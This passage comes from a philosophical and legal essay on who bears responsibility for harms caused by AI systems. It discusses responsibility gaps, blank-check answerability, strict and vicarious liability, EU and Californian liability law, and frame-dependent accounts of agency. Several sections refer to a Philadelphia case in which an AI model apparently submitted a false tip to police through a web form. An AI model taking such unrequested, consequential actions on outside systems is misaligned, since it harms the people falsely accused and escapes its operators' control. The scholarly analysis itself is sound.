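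For many purposes, we need much less than List's theory. The Philadelphia police needed someone who could receive a complaint, explain what had happened and change how the tests worked. They could see that Anthropic could do these things without asking whether it had beliefs. A theory of agency becomes more useful if we want to say that the company itself deserves blame, in addition to any blame its staff deserve.

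List also proposes that regulators let powerful organisations work in high-stakes fields only if they have structures that make them fit to be held responsible. People would first decide that a company must be able to answer for its actions, and the company would then have to develop the capacities to do so. Its moral agency would partly result from a normative decision, which counts against the view that we must settle who is an agent before we make any normative judgments.

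### The accountability theorem

In April 2026, Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, published what they describe as a proof that some groups of humans and AI agents make it impossible to assign responsibility properly. They divide responsibility for each outcome into shares and require four things:

- Only those who causally affected an outcome may have a share of it.
- Nobody's share may exceed the probability of the outcome, given what they did and knew.
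- At least one person or system must have a share above some minimum.
- The shares must add up to 1.

The theorem concerns groups that contain a loop, in which people and AI systems keep influencing one another. For example, a diagnostic model's output might go to a treatment model, whose output goes to a doctor, whose notes go back to the diagnostic model. Tibebu and Shemtaga assume that each AI system's behaviour is a mixture of what its supervisor would want and what it decides for itself. They also assume that the members of a loop eventually settle into a stable pattern, and that someone has some ability to foresee an outcome if and only if they have some effect on it.

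They measure an AI system's autonomy by multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1. The first is high if the system's beliefs are independent of its supervisor's. The second is the probability that the system does something its supervisor would not approve. The figure for the loop, *a*, is the lowest product among its systems.

Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that some outcomes depend only on the members of the loop, and that no member can foresee such an outcome with a probability above 1 − *a*. In a loop with *n* members, their shares of responsibility can then add up to at most *n*(1 − *a*). If *a* is greater than 1 − 1/*n*, this total is less than 1 and some responsibility is left over. With three members, the threshold is about 0.67. If *a* is 0.7, each member can have at most 0.3, and at least a tenth of the responsibility belongs to nobody. Tibebu and Shemtaga acknowledge that this argument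 does not use the third requirement.

The limit on foresight is the weakest step. Suppose a loop with *a* = 0.7 can have only two outcomes, harm and no harm. The limit is supposed to apply to both, so no member could give either a probability above 30%. But the two probabilities must add up to 100%. People can often foresee a result without being able to predict an AI system's decisions, just as someone who can't say which card comes next can be fairly sure it will not be the ace of spades. Tibebu and Shemtaga also report simulations of 3,000 groups, but these calculate the leftover responsibility from the theorem's formula, so they could not have revealed this problem.

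The requirements also conflict when no AI is involved. Suppose a driver overtakes on a bend, thinking there is a 10% chance of a crash, and crashes. Her share of the responsibility can't exceed 0.1, but it also has to be 1, because the shares must add up to 1 and nobody else contributed. Most of us would blame her fully, because taking such a risk was reckless. The contradiction comes from treating the probability of a harm as a limit on how much responsibility someone can bear for it.

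The model also leaves out the most promising way of closing the gap, which is to hold developers responsible for earlier choices whose risks they could foresee. The theorem is about outcomes that only members of the loop affect. A developer who built one of the AI systems but takes no part in the loop is assumed to have no effect on these outcomes, and so can have no share of the responsibility. The theorem therefore does not rule out holding developers responsible for those earlier choices.

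The measure of autonomy presupposes a minimal account of agency. Tibebu and Shemtaga define an agent as something with internal states, observations, possible actions, and rules for updating its states and choosing what to do. A thermostat is an agent by this definition. Its "beliefs" are just the probabilities that follow from its information, so one can apply the measure without asking whether it really believes anything.

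Such a thin account is enough to measure how independently a system behaves, but not to decide whether it can bear responsibility. Tibebu and Shemtaga allow AI systems to bear shares of responsibility. In one of their examples, a hospital loop with two AI models and one doctor, *a* is 0.175, so each member can bear up to 0.825. The three limits add up to 2.475, and Tibebu and Shemtaga conclude that responsibility can be fully assigned. But if the models can't bear responsibility, only the doctor can, and her limit of 0.825 leaves at least 17.5% of it unassigned.

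## Responsibility without fault in morality and law

Several philosophers would avoid leaving harms with no one responsible by dropping the assumption that responsibility requires fault. A developer could then be responsible for what its system does even when everyone took care. Lawyers have long worked with this idea. In many legal systems, the owner of an escaped tiger has to pay for the injuries it causes, however strong its cage was. Such rules also seem to do without a theory of agency, since a court can apply them without asking what the tiger intended.

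### Signing a blank check

Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, agree with Sparrow that we could not properly punish either the programmers or the autonomous aircraft for bombing surrendering soldiers. But they think a high-ranking person, such as a president or general, could agree in advance to take the blame for whatever such machines do. They call this a "blank check" because the signer doesn't know how much blame she will have to take, although everyone knows who signed. Accepting the blame would be a condition of holding the office, much as a ship's captain accepts blame for what her officers do. If nobody is willing to accept it, they argue, the machines should not be used.

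The arrangement needs no causal link between the signer and the bombing apart from the agreement. In this respect it resembles scapegoating, but Champagne and Tonkens argue that consent makes it fair. The signer must be informed and willing. In their view, anyone who forces her to sign is arguably responsible instead.

Champagne and Tonkens (2023), in *A Comparative Defense of Self-initiated Prospective Moral Answerability for Autonomous Robot harm*, extend the proposal to all autonomous robots and compare it with the alternatives. A mob that picks a culprit after the harm is scapegoating her, and a group that picks one beforehand without her consent is framing her. Someone who volunteers only after the harm is a martyr. Champagne and Tonkens would reject a martyr's offer, just as a film star who volunteered to go to prison for the genocide in Darfur should be refused. Someone who volunteers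 beforehand to answer for any harm can still refuse to switch the robot on, so she has a strong reason to test it first.

The blank check allows people to blame and even punish the signer without the usual basis of fault. The philosopher Maximilian Kiener objected in 2022 that nobody can fittingly blame a faultless person, even one who has declared herself responsible. Champagne and Tonkens reply that the signer is indirectly at fault, because she knew that the robot might cause harm and it would have done nothing if she had not vouched for it.

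But if switching the robot on was reckless, we can blame her for that whether or not she signed anything. If the risk was reasonable, it is unclear how her signature could make her blameworthy. Champagne and Tonkens mention parents who vouch for a grown child's mortgage. When the child stops paying, the parents owe the bank money, but they have not wronged the bank. A signature can create a debt, but it is much less clear that it can make someone deserve punishment. No court would let a mother serve her son's prison sentence, even if she had offered to before he committed the crime.

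The proposal also relies on claims about agency. Champagne and Tonkens say that nobody can vouch for what the Pope does tomorrow, because the Pope is already responsible for his own actions. They intend the blank check only for robots that make their own decisions but cannot suffer. If a robot makes no decisions of its own, they think we can hold people responsible in the ordinary way, and if it can suffer, we can punish the robot. We would therefore have to know whether a robot makes its own decisions and whether it can suffer before we knew whether it needed a blank check. A government could avoid this by requiring a signature for every powerful system, much as it requires insurance for every car.

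### Owing an answer after an accident

In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener argues that a person can be answerable for a harm without being to blame for it. His main example comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. If he shrugged and said that it was bad luck and had nothing to do with him, we would find him callous. Kiener concludes that the driver is "strictly" answerable to the child's parents. On his account, a person is answerable for a harm if she caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against harms of that kind. The driver had an obligation to guard against hitting people, and he hit the child even though he met that obligation.

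His answer could be as short as saying that he did his best and that the accident was beyond his control. Unlike a witness's report, this acknowledges his own part and assures the parents that he did not treat their child's life lightly. Kiener thinks the driver owes them this answer even if they already know he was careful.

Kiener's argument builds on the legal philosopher John Gardner's view that a reason does not disappear when someone fails to act on it. If a father has a reason to take his children to the beach today but doesn't take them, he has a reason to take them tomorrow or at least to apologise. Similarly, after the accident, the driver's reason to protect pedestrians becomes a reason to do the next best thing, which includes answering to the parents. Kiener claims only that this is the best explanation of such cases. Shoemaker disagrees because he thinks people are answerable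 only for what reflects their judgment, and this accident does not reflect the driver's.

One could also object that the driver's callousness shows only that he has new duties, not that he is responsible for the death, since a passer-by who stepped over the injured child would be callous too. But the passer-by would owe the child only help, whereas the driver also owes the parents an account of what he did. Kiener's view explains this difference well.

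When an AI system causes harm, many people may be in the driver's position. In one of Kiener's examples, Carol designs software for a self-driving car that sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road and speeds up. Dan, who owns the car, has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip badly in the wet. The software and the tyres together cause a crash that neither would have caused alone. Kiener holds Carol and Dan each answerable for the whole crash. The size of their contributions may affect how strong their obligations to answer are, but not whether they have them. The same goes for any testers, regulators and safety consultants who contributed.

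Kiener therefore thinks AI creates an abundance of responsibility instead of a gap, and that this leads to a dilemma. There are too many responsible people to hold them all answerable in practice, but singling out a few would be arbitrary and unjust. He suggests that volunteers could help. If someone steps forward to take responsibility, others can hold her answerable without singling her out unfairly.

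The dilemma seems less serious when people are asked for answers than when they are punished. It would be unfair to fine only Carol, but asking her first is hardly unfair, especially if she knows the most about the software. Kiener himself says it may be appropriate to approach those with greater responsibility first. A company can also collect explanations from hundreds of employees and publish a single account, as Anthropic did after the false tip in Philadelphia.

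Kiener still allows blame when someone's answer reveals a fault. When it reveals none, he challenges those who worry about responsibility gaps to explain why anyone would need blame once people reliably answered for harms. This is a fair challenge if everyone took care, but it will not persuade people who think some harms call for retribution.

### Parents, programmers and hot gravy

Sometimes we expect people to make amends for what someone else did. In *Mind the Gap*, Goetze (2022) imagines a child who angrily pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap at a family dinner. We expect the child's parents to apologise, check that the cousin is unhurt and help clean up. If they only scolded the child, as a stranger at the next table might, we would think they had failed to understand something about being parents.

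Goetze calls the parents' relationship to the child's behaviour "moral entanglement". It arises when it is unclear how far a person's own agency is involved in what someone or something else does. The parents did not pour the gravy, but they did a lot to make the child who he is. Similarly, developers choose a model's training data and decide what to reward and when training is complete, so it is hard to say where their agency ends and the system's behaviour begins. If the system harms someone, Goetze thinks its developers should apologise, explain what happened, offer compensation where they can, and fix the system or stop making it.

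On this account, we can expect a person to respond to a harm much as a blameworthy person should, including by feeling some regret about it, without claiming that she is blameworthy. The account also allows for credit. The owner of a dog that rescues a stranger can accept some praise, and so can the developers of an AI system that does good.

Goetze bases the strength of these obligations on how important the connection is to a person's identity. An engineer who thinks of programming as her calling would then owe victims more than a colleague who did the same work only for the money. That seems unfair to the first engineer and too lenient on the second.

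Another problem with Goetze's view is that it makes the obligations depend on uncertainty. Goetze explains the lorry driver's case by saying that it is unclear what the driver might have done differently. But Kiener stipulates that the driver was not at fault, and the parents still seem to deserve an answer. Similarly, if a perfect record showed which parts of a system's behaviour came from its developers' decisions, the developers would not owe its victims any less. Kiener's view handles these cases better because it bases the obligations on causing the harm rather than on doubt about who did what. However, Goetze's view covers more cases, including employees who apologise for pollution they had no direct role in causing.

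Goetze also claims that present systems cannot be responsible, because they have no intentions and do not respond to moral reasons. The developers' duties don't seem to depend on this claim. Parents may owe an apology for a teenager's crime even if the teenager is fully responsible for it.

### Three cyclists and four boats

In *Faultless responsibility*, Floridi (2016) spreads responsibility more widely. He considers harms that result from many individually harmless acts. For example, a hundred people may each catch a harmless number of fish but together empty the lake. Since none of them meant to empty it, an ethics based only on intentions may imply that nobody is responsible.

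Floridi's solution borrows from the way engineers train neural networks. When a network gives a wrong answer, a procedure called backpropagation works backwards from the error and adjusts the connections that contributed to it. Floridi would start from the harm, identify everyone who helped to cause it, treat each as fully responsible by default, and excuse anyone who can show they were not involved. Society would then use laws, incentives and social pressure to change what people do, and repeat the process until the results are acceptable.

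Floridi illustrates this with two rulings by the Dutch Supreme Court. Dutch law allowed at most two cyclists to ride side by side. In 1948, the court held all three cyclists riding abreast fully responsible, because any of them could easily have corrected the violation. The law also allowed at most three boats to moor side by side on the river Merwede. When a fourth joined a row of three, the court ruled in 1931 that only the fourth was responsible, because it would have been much harder for the others to move.

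These rulings fit badly with the idea of responsibility without fault. A cyclist who sees a third rider join her and keeps going could easily have stopped. The court excused the three boats because they had less control. Floridi also suggests adjusting responsibility to people's ability to avoid the outcome, for example when two cyclists are chained together and riding to a locksmith. This adjustment brings back the control condition in another form.

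Floridi gives up intention and fault, but it is less clear how far he gives up blame. He calls those who cause a harm blameable, but says the purpose of making them all responsible is to prevent harm, not to blame or punish. He also wants everyone to know the rule in advance, so that they can restrain one another. He concedes that the rule may sometimes be unfair and could make people too cautious. For example, some cyclists might stop riding in pairs in case a third person joins them.

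A program in one of Floridi's networks can share the responsibility if it meets three conditions close to the criteria for agency that he and Sanders proposed earlier. His account therefore still relies on a theory of agency, although it does not require intentions.

### Strict and vicarious liability

Strict liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm without proof of fault. It takes several forms. Someone who uses explosives may have to pay for any damage the explosives cause. A manufacturer is liable only if its product was defective, but it may be liable even if it took reasonable care in making the product.

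Vicarious liability makes one party pay for another's wrong. If a baker's driver carelessly hits a cyclist while delivering bread, the baker has to compensate the cyclist, even if she chose and trained the driver well. But the cyclist normally has to show that the driver did something wrong. Applying this rule to AI therefore requires some way of saying that a system's behaviour was wrongful.

Many legal rules depend on what someone intended or knew. If AI systems have no intentions, a company might escape these rules by replacing its employees with software. In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions* (2024), the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin propose to judge AI by objective standards, which concern outward behaviour and its risks, and to hold the people and companies that make and use it responsible. If a chatbot falsely says that a teacher has been convicted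 of fraud, a court could ask whether the company had taken reasonable steps to prevent such statements, rather than whether the chatbot knew this one was false. Ayres and Balkin argue that a company should not owe less care because it uses an AI system instead of a person.

Courts already judge people by similar objective standards. A naturally clumsy driver has to drive as carefully as a reasonable person would, even if he is trying his best. Ayres and Balkin's premise that AI lacks intentions is a claim about agency, and List would dispute it for many systems. Objective standards would still work if the premise were false, because a court that applies them does not need to know what the system intended. But these standards cannot distinguish deliberate harm from an accident, which matters much more for punishment than for compensation.

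### The new European rules and California's AB 316

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, extends strict product liability to software. According to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*, it entered into force on December 8, 2024, and member states have until December 9, 2026, to put it into national law. It applies to products that reach the market after that deadline, while the old rules from 1985 still cover earlier ones.

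EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495* gives the central rule, which entitles any natural person who suffers damage from a defective product to compensation. The directive's opening statements, in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*, treat developers of software, including AI systems, as manufacturers, but exclude free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

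A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. In deciding this, a court must consider the effect of any ability the product has to keep learning after its release. The injured person normally has to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them, but a court can presume the defect or the link if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claim is likely to be true. Among other defences, a manufacturer is usually not liable if scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although member states can remove this defence.

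The directive covers injuries, including medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property and data. As ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out, a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand is liable without fault for injuries, but not for money that the agent loses. An agent that makes a disastrous investment for its user therefore falls outside these rules. So would the false tip in Philadelphia, since nobody was injured and no property was damaged.

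A separate AI Liability Directive would have made it easier to prove fault in some of the remaining cases, but the European Commission withdrew the proposal. Jahangir says in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026) that recent incidents with AI agents, some during testing, have intensified the debate about who should be responsible. Stanciuc reports in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (2026) that members of the European Parliament disagree about whether to bring such rules back, and that one Green member compared harmful AI to a phone charger that explodes in someone's house.

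California took a different approach in AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue in its defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. The law doesn't create strict liability. The injured person still has to prove a case, and the defendant can still argue that it did not cause the harm, that it could not have foreseen it, or that someone else was at fault.

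Under AB 316, a developer in California cannot excuse itself by arguing that its own system was an intervening agent, like Bob in Halpern's gasoline example. For this defense, it does not matter legally whether the system is an agent. But the developer can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the system would do. Matthias's argument relied mainly on such unpredictability, so much of it still applies under the law.

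None of these lawmakers had to wait for philosophers to agree about agency. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026) quotes a statement in Singapore's official framework for AI agents that there is "no consensus on what defines an agent".

### Who pays 100,000 dollars

Suppose a shop uses a delivery robot that runs on a developer's AI software. The robot hits a pedestrian, whose medical bills and lost earnings come to $100,000. Who must pay depends on the legal rule and on what the developer and the shop did. Assume that under the fault rule each careless party pays only its own share, and that when both were careless, a court assigns 70% of the fault to the developer and 30% to the shop.

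| What happened | Fault rule | Strict product liability |
|---|---|---|
| Both were careless, and the software was defective | The developer pays 70,000 and the shop 30,000 | The developer pays 100,000 and can try to recover 30,000 from the shop |
| Only the shop was careless, and the software was not defective | The shop pays 100,000 | The developer pays nothing, and the shop pays 100,000 because it was at fault |
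| Both were careful, but the software was defective | The pedestrian bears the loss | The developer pays 100,000 |
| Both were careful, and the software was not defective | The pedestrian bears the loss | The pedestrian bears the loss |

If both were careless, the two rules may produce the same final split. But if the shop is bankrupt, the pedestrian gets only 70,000 dollars under the fault rule, whereas under strict liability she gets the full amount and the developer bears the remaining 30,000.

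The rules differ most when both parties were careful but the software was defective. Strict product liability then closes the gap in compensation. It does not do so when there was no defect, for example if the pedestrian stepped out too late for any robot to stop. A stricter rule, like the one for explosives, would make the shop pay even then, simply for running the robot.

To apply the fault rule, a court has to know what each party could have foreseen and prevented. One well-known test, from the American judge Learned Hand, compares the cost of a precaution with the harm it could be expected to prevent. Suppose more testing would have reduced the chance of this accident from 10% to 2%. The expected loss would have fallen from 10,000 dollars to 2,000, a saving of 8,000. By this test, the developer was careless to skip the tests if they cost 5,000 dollars, but reasonable to skip them if they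 cost 12,000.

Under strict product liability, the court needs to know only that the pedestrian was hurt, that the software was defective and that the defect caused the injury. It doesn't need these figures, but the developer will use them if it knows them and expects to pay for the accident. Without the tests, the developer's expected cost is 10,000 dollars. If the tests cost 5,000, its expected cost with them is 5,000 + 2,000 = 7,000, so it will run them. If they cost 12,000, its expected cost with them is 14,000, so it will skip them and pay if the accident happens.

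Under the explosives rule, the court needs to know even less, only that the robot caused the injury and that the shop was running it. None of these rules requires anyone to find out whether the robot is an agent. Applying them still takes normative judgment, because what counts as a defect depends on how much safety people are entitled to expect.

### Why compensation is not blame

A developer that reasonably skips the 12,000-dollar tests may still have to pay for the accident, although it has done nothing wrong. The law makes it pay because somebody has to bear the loss, and the developer may be better able to do so than the pedestrian. That is a good reason to make the developer pay but not to resent it, so moral responsibility may need a theory of agency even if legal liability doesn't.

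Compensation and blame also add up differently. If three people are each fully liable for a loss of 100,000 dollars, the victim can recover the whole sum from any of them, but she cannot collect more than that in total. Blame has no such limit, so if three people deliberately drown a man together, each can be fully to blame for his death, not just a third to blame.

Goetze argues that strict liability solves "the wrong problem". It leaves open how we should treat the person who has to pay, and it has no counterpart for praise. It also varies between legal systems, which may themselves be unjust. Champagne and Tonkens similarly say that a system based only on compensation would avoid questions about a robot's consciousness but leave out justice. Many victims of a rich company's recklessness would agree with them if the company simply sent a check.

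The law still offers some support for a weaker conclusion. A guest who breaks a vase because the shelf gives way has done nothing wrong, but a decent guest apologises and may offer to help pay for it. The lorry driver's case also shows that people can owe something for a harm that was not their fault. If moral responsibility includes being open to a demand for justification, Kiener has described a kind of moral responsibility that requires no fault.

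An answer in Kiener's sense requires an agent, because it has to explain what someone was trying to do and acknowledge what they owe to others. The parents can ask the lorry driver for such an answer, but not the lorry's brakes. Compensation requires no understanding of the accident, so it can come from an insurance fund.

Accepting responsibility also takes more than saying the right words. Nobody would honour a blank check that a four-year-old had signed on behalf of a fleet of military robots. A language model can write "I accept full responsibility" as fluently as a general can. To count this as acceptance, we would have to know whether the model understood what it was taking on and had anything to lose, which we can know about a general without a theory of agency.

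## Whether facts about agents can settle who is responsible

Questions about what a system understands, or whether it can choose, keep coming up even in accounts designed to avoid them. Judgments of responsibility might depend on three things, and the case for each is different. The recurrence of these questions therefore does not by itself show that normative analysis always requires a descriptive theory of what agents are before anyone can say who ought to answer for a harm.

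### Facts, a concept or a theory

- Particular facts about capacities. Suppose two nurses each give a patient ten times the right dose. One misread a clear label, and the other used a bottle that the manufacturer had mislabelled. If we blame only one of them, we have to be able to point to a fact that makes the difference, such as what she could have known. The same goes for machines. If two systems were alike in every respect, including their histories and circumstances, it could not be true that only one of them was to blame.
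- A shared concept of an agent. People who disagree about whether an agent is to blame need to mean roughly the same thing by "agent". *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) calls definitions of AI agents "nebulous", and the computer industry uses the word more loosely than philosophers do. A company could say that "the agent did it", meaning only that a program carried out the task, and leave a jury to imagine something like a disobedient employee.
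- A complete theory of agency. Facts do not come with labels saying which of them matter. Two experts may agree that a model makes plans and accepts corrections but forgets them the next day, and still disagree about whether it is an agent. Without a theory, people with money at stake can pick whichever answer suits them. A theory would make them treat like cases alike.

The argument that responsibility depends on particular facts about agents is very hard to resist, but establishing those facts may not require a theory of agency. We don't need a theory of nurses to find out what a nurse could have known. The argument that we need a shared concept of agency is weaker, because we can often replace the word "agent" with a more specific question, as Behdadi and Munthe recommend. But to ask whether an AI system can learn from a correction, we have to agree on what the system includes, for example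 whether it includes the software around the model.

The argument for a complete theory shows that one would be useful, but not that one is available. A purely descriptive theory would have to identify agents without relying on anyone's view of what matters. Two papers written mostly by Google DeepMind researchers suggest different answers about whether this is possible.

### A mouse, some ice and some cheese

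*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar et al., 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world differently. By this definition, a firm that sets its prices to make a profit is an agent, because it would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would not change size if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

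Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it meant to go 75% of the time and slips the other way 25%. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 90% and in the left-hand square otherwise. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it chooses left, its chance is 0.3. A mouse that has learned how the squares work will therefore go right.

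An experimenter now makes changes and gives the mouse enough trials to learn about them.

1. She moves the cheese, so that it is usually on the left. The two chances swap, and the mouse starts choosing left.
2. She puts the cheese back and makes the ice so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the opposite side from the one it chose. It again starts choosing left, because that is now the best way to end up on the right.
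3. She makes the mouse's choice irrelevant, for example by carrying it to a random square whatever it does. Moving the cheese no longer affects what it chooses. This shows that it had been adapting because of what its choice would bring about.
4. She lets it move freely again but hands out cheese at random, wherever the mouse is. The mouse stops adapting to the ice. Its position was therefore only a means, and the cheese was the goal.

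Kenton and colleagues turn these steps into an algorithm. They prove that, under certain assumptions, it correctly identifies the decisions and goals in a system. One assumption is that every agent always makes the best choice available to it. People often don't, so the proof does not strictly cover them, but the basic test still makes sense for them, since most people would, for example, change their route to work if a bridge closed.

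Under this test, a thermostat is an agent only when considered together with the process that created it. If someone replaced the heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still switch it on whenever the room was cold, making the room colder. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler. Kenton and colleagues say the same about most systems trained by trial and error, because the training process adapts to the effects of actions but the finished system generally does not.

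The result also depends on which variables the experimenter includes. The mouse's position looks like its goal if she leaves out the cheese, and like a decision if she leaves out the mouse's choice. The level of detail matters too. Some learning systems have a part called the critic, which predicts how much reward each action will bring, and a part called the actor, which uses those predictions to choose actions. A detailed model of such a system contains two agents, one aiming at accurate predictions and the other at actions the critic rates highly. A coarser model contains a single agent that pursues reward. Kenton and colleagues regard both models as accurate.

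### Four ways in which agency depends on a frame

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that this kind of relativity affects every part of agency. They define agency by four conditions, adapted mainly from work by the philosopher Xabier Barandiaran and others. They argue that each condition needs a "reference frame", which is a set of commitments about how to apply the conditions.

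- Individuality: an agent has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which can count as part of the person or as part of the world, depending on the activity. Similarly, one can draw the boundary of a learning system around its whole neural network or only around the last few layers, and what counts as its best strategy may change as a result.
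- Source of action: an agent does things instead of merely having things happen to it. A bird flaps its wings, whereas a wrecking ball knocks down a wall. To find the source of an action in a causal model, however, one must first choose the variables, and Kenton and colleagues show that the choice can affect the answer.
- Goals: an agent pursues something. But one can describe any system as pursuing some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° could have the goal of setting it to 20°, and a rock could have the goal of rolling downhill. To dismiss such goals as meaningless, we need a further principle, such as preferring simple explanations.
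- Adaptivity: an agent adjusts what it does in light of its goals. Consider a program with a fixed rule that assigns an action to each input. It does different things in different situations, so in one sense it adapts. It also does the same thing whenever the same situation recurs, so in another sense it never does.

Abel and colleagues conclude that we can say whether something is an agent only relative to a frame, and they call the choice of frame arbitrary. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof for later.

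The argument about adaptivity may show only that the word has two meanings. Whether a man is tall depends on whether we mean tall for a jockey or tall for a basketball player, but once we say which, his height settles whether he is tall. The argument about goals is stronger, because watching a system cannot rule out every odd goal. Experiments do help rule some out, though. If we tilt the hill the other way, the rock rolls the other way and never looks for another route down.

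Enactivists hold that agents draw their own boundaries. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) describes their account as basing agency on how living things organise themselves. A cell, for example, builds and repairs its own membrane whether or not anyone observes it. Barandiaran holds this view, so the definition that Abel and colleagues adapted was meant to exclude boundaries chosen by an observer. In 2025, he and a co-author concluded that current language models are not agents. If enactivists are right, the boundary of a mouse is a fact about the mouse. But a language model has no membrane, so anyone who considers it an agent still has to decide where it ends.

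### The false tip in two frames

The Philadelphia case shows what difference this decision makes. To apply the test from *Discovering Agents*, suppose the button on the police form had deleted the typed text instead of sending it. Would the system have behaved differently once it could detect the change?

On a strict reading of the test, the model alone was not an agent with respect to the tip. Its weights were fixed, so if the two versions of the page looked the same, it would have been just as likely to fill in the form on either. But it could not have learned of the difference from the page. On a page with a notice that detectives read every message, the model might have stopped, though one would have to run the experiment to find out.

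Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, build on the same definition but count adjusting to such text as a form of adaptation. They treat agency as a matter of degree. A thermostat has fixed responses and no model of the effects of its actions. A language model adjusts to its context but, in their view, tracks only correlations. A person can imagine what would have happened otherwise and change her whole strategy.

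The larger system, which includes the software that filled in the form and the company that ran it, passes the test because it adapted to the effects of its actions, even though this took more than two months. When Anthropic found out where the message had gone, it cut off live internet access and began to change its training. It would presumably have done neither if the button had deleted the text. Miehling and colleagues likewise argue that a system of models, tools and people can have a kind of agency that its parts lack.

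So the verdict on agency changes with the frame, but the two verdicts are compatible because they are about different systems. Someone could accept both, and know everything relevant about how the model and the company behaved, and still have to decide which of them should answer for the tip.

Deciding what to count as the agent is normative when people use that decision to pick out whom to blame. If a company says that "the agent" sent the tip and means only the model, it makes its own part harder to see. If the police treat the model and the company as one system, they imply that the company should answer for what the model does. An engineer who draws a boundary to predict what the model will do next makes no claim about who is responsible, so that choice is not normative.

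The wide frame also passes the test rather easily. A thermostat and its owner together form a system that adapts, since the owner will replace the thermostat if it starts to freeze the house. But being part of a system that is an agent does not make something an agent or give it a share of the blame.

### When one frame explains more than another

One can reply that the choice of frame is not arbitrary, because some frames explain behaviour better than others. Someone who leaves the cheese out of the mouse example will think the mouse wants to be on the right, and wrongly predict that it will keep going right after the cheese moves. This reply fits List's view that successful explanation is evidence of real agency, and Abel and colleagues themselves mention predictive or explanatory power as one possible way to choose a frame.

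The reply does show that some frames are bad, but it does not always rule out all but one. Studying the model and the page helps us predict what the model will type into the next form, but studying the company is more useful for predicting whether the model will still be sending such forms next month. Which frame is better depends on what we want to know.

The description of agents that best predicts behavior may be the wrong one for assigning blame. Suppose two burglars want the same haul and coordinate so well that we can best predict their movements by treating them as a single agent. If one of them shoots a guard against the other's wishes, we still want to know which one fired. Similarly, when a person and a robot assistant share exactly the same goal, the algorithm in *Discovering Agents* assigns all their decisions to one agent. Kenton and colleagues consider this an error and hope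 to correct it. The error may be harmless when predicting what the pair will do, but it would be serious when assigning blame, since it is unfair to blame one party for the other's decision merely because they wanted the same thing.

### Profiles of agency

If there is no single yes-or-no answer to whether a system is an agent, it may be better to ask how much of each relevant property it has. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) proposes four dimensions, each scored from 0 to 5. Autonomy is how far a system can act without outside direction. Efficacy combines how much it can change its surroundings with how consequential those surroundings are. Goal complexity is how far it can break a difficult goal into parts and balance them, and generality is how many kinds of task it can do. None of the four requires a system to have mental states like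 ours.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, a chatbot without tools | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools such as a browser | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The comparison is still useful, although the systems are a few years old. A single ranking would not capture the differences between them, since the car acts more independently than the chatbot but can do fewer kinds of things. A system's profile also changes with its setting. A filter that blocked form submissions would have lowered the efficacy of the model in Philadelphia without altering the model. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel ask when such changes turn one agent into another, and recommend reassessing systems regularly for each use.

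Profiles can help us judge developers and operators. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest that occasional reviews may be enough for a system with very restricted autonomy, while a highly autonomous one may need continuous monitoring and a way for people to override it. A company that put a highly autonomous system on the road and checked it once a year would probably be careless. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes a different profile, based on how rigid a system's preferences are, how independently it operates and how persistently it pursues its goals, and suggests that insurers use it to set their prices. An insurer can charge more for a system with rigid preferences without deciding whether rigidity is a moral fault.

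But a high score does not make a system a better target of blame, because none of the dimensions measures whether it understands moral reasons. A prisoner in solitary confinement can do almost nothing without permission and has little effect on the world, yet he is as much to blame for spitting at a guard as a free man would be. The self-driving car scores at least 4 on three dimensions, and nobody would think it deserved blame for that reason.

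The profiles are also partly evaluative. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate an agent's surroundings as more consequential if they matter more to human life and well-being. This is sensible, because a regulator cares more about a hospital than about a video game. But it means the score already includes a judgment about what matters before anyone uses it to decide what the operator owes.

Fourie objects that profiles show how much agency a system has but not what type. He classifies agency as moral or legal, individual or collective, and human or non-human, which gives eight types. He sorts these by how widely people accept them.

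| Bearer | Moral agency | Legal agency |
|---|---|---|
| One human | Conventional: an adult who can do right or wrong | Conventional: an adult who can sign a contract |
| A group of humans | Contested: a nation blamed for atrocities | Contested: co-authors jointly liable for libel |
| A non-human individual | Controversial: an AI system open to blame | Controversial: an AI system that could itself be liable |
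| A non-human collective | Contested: a company open to moral blame | Conventional: a company that can be sued |

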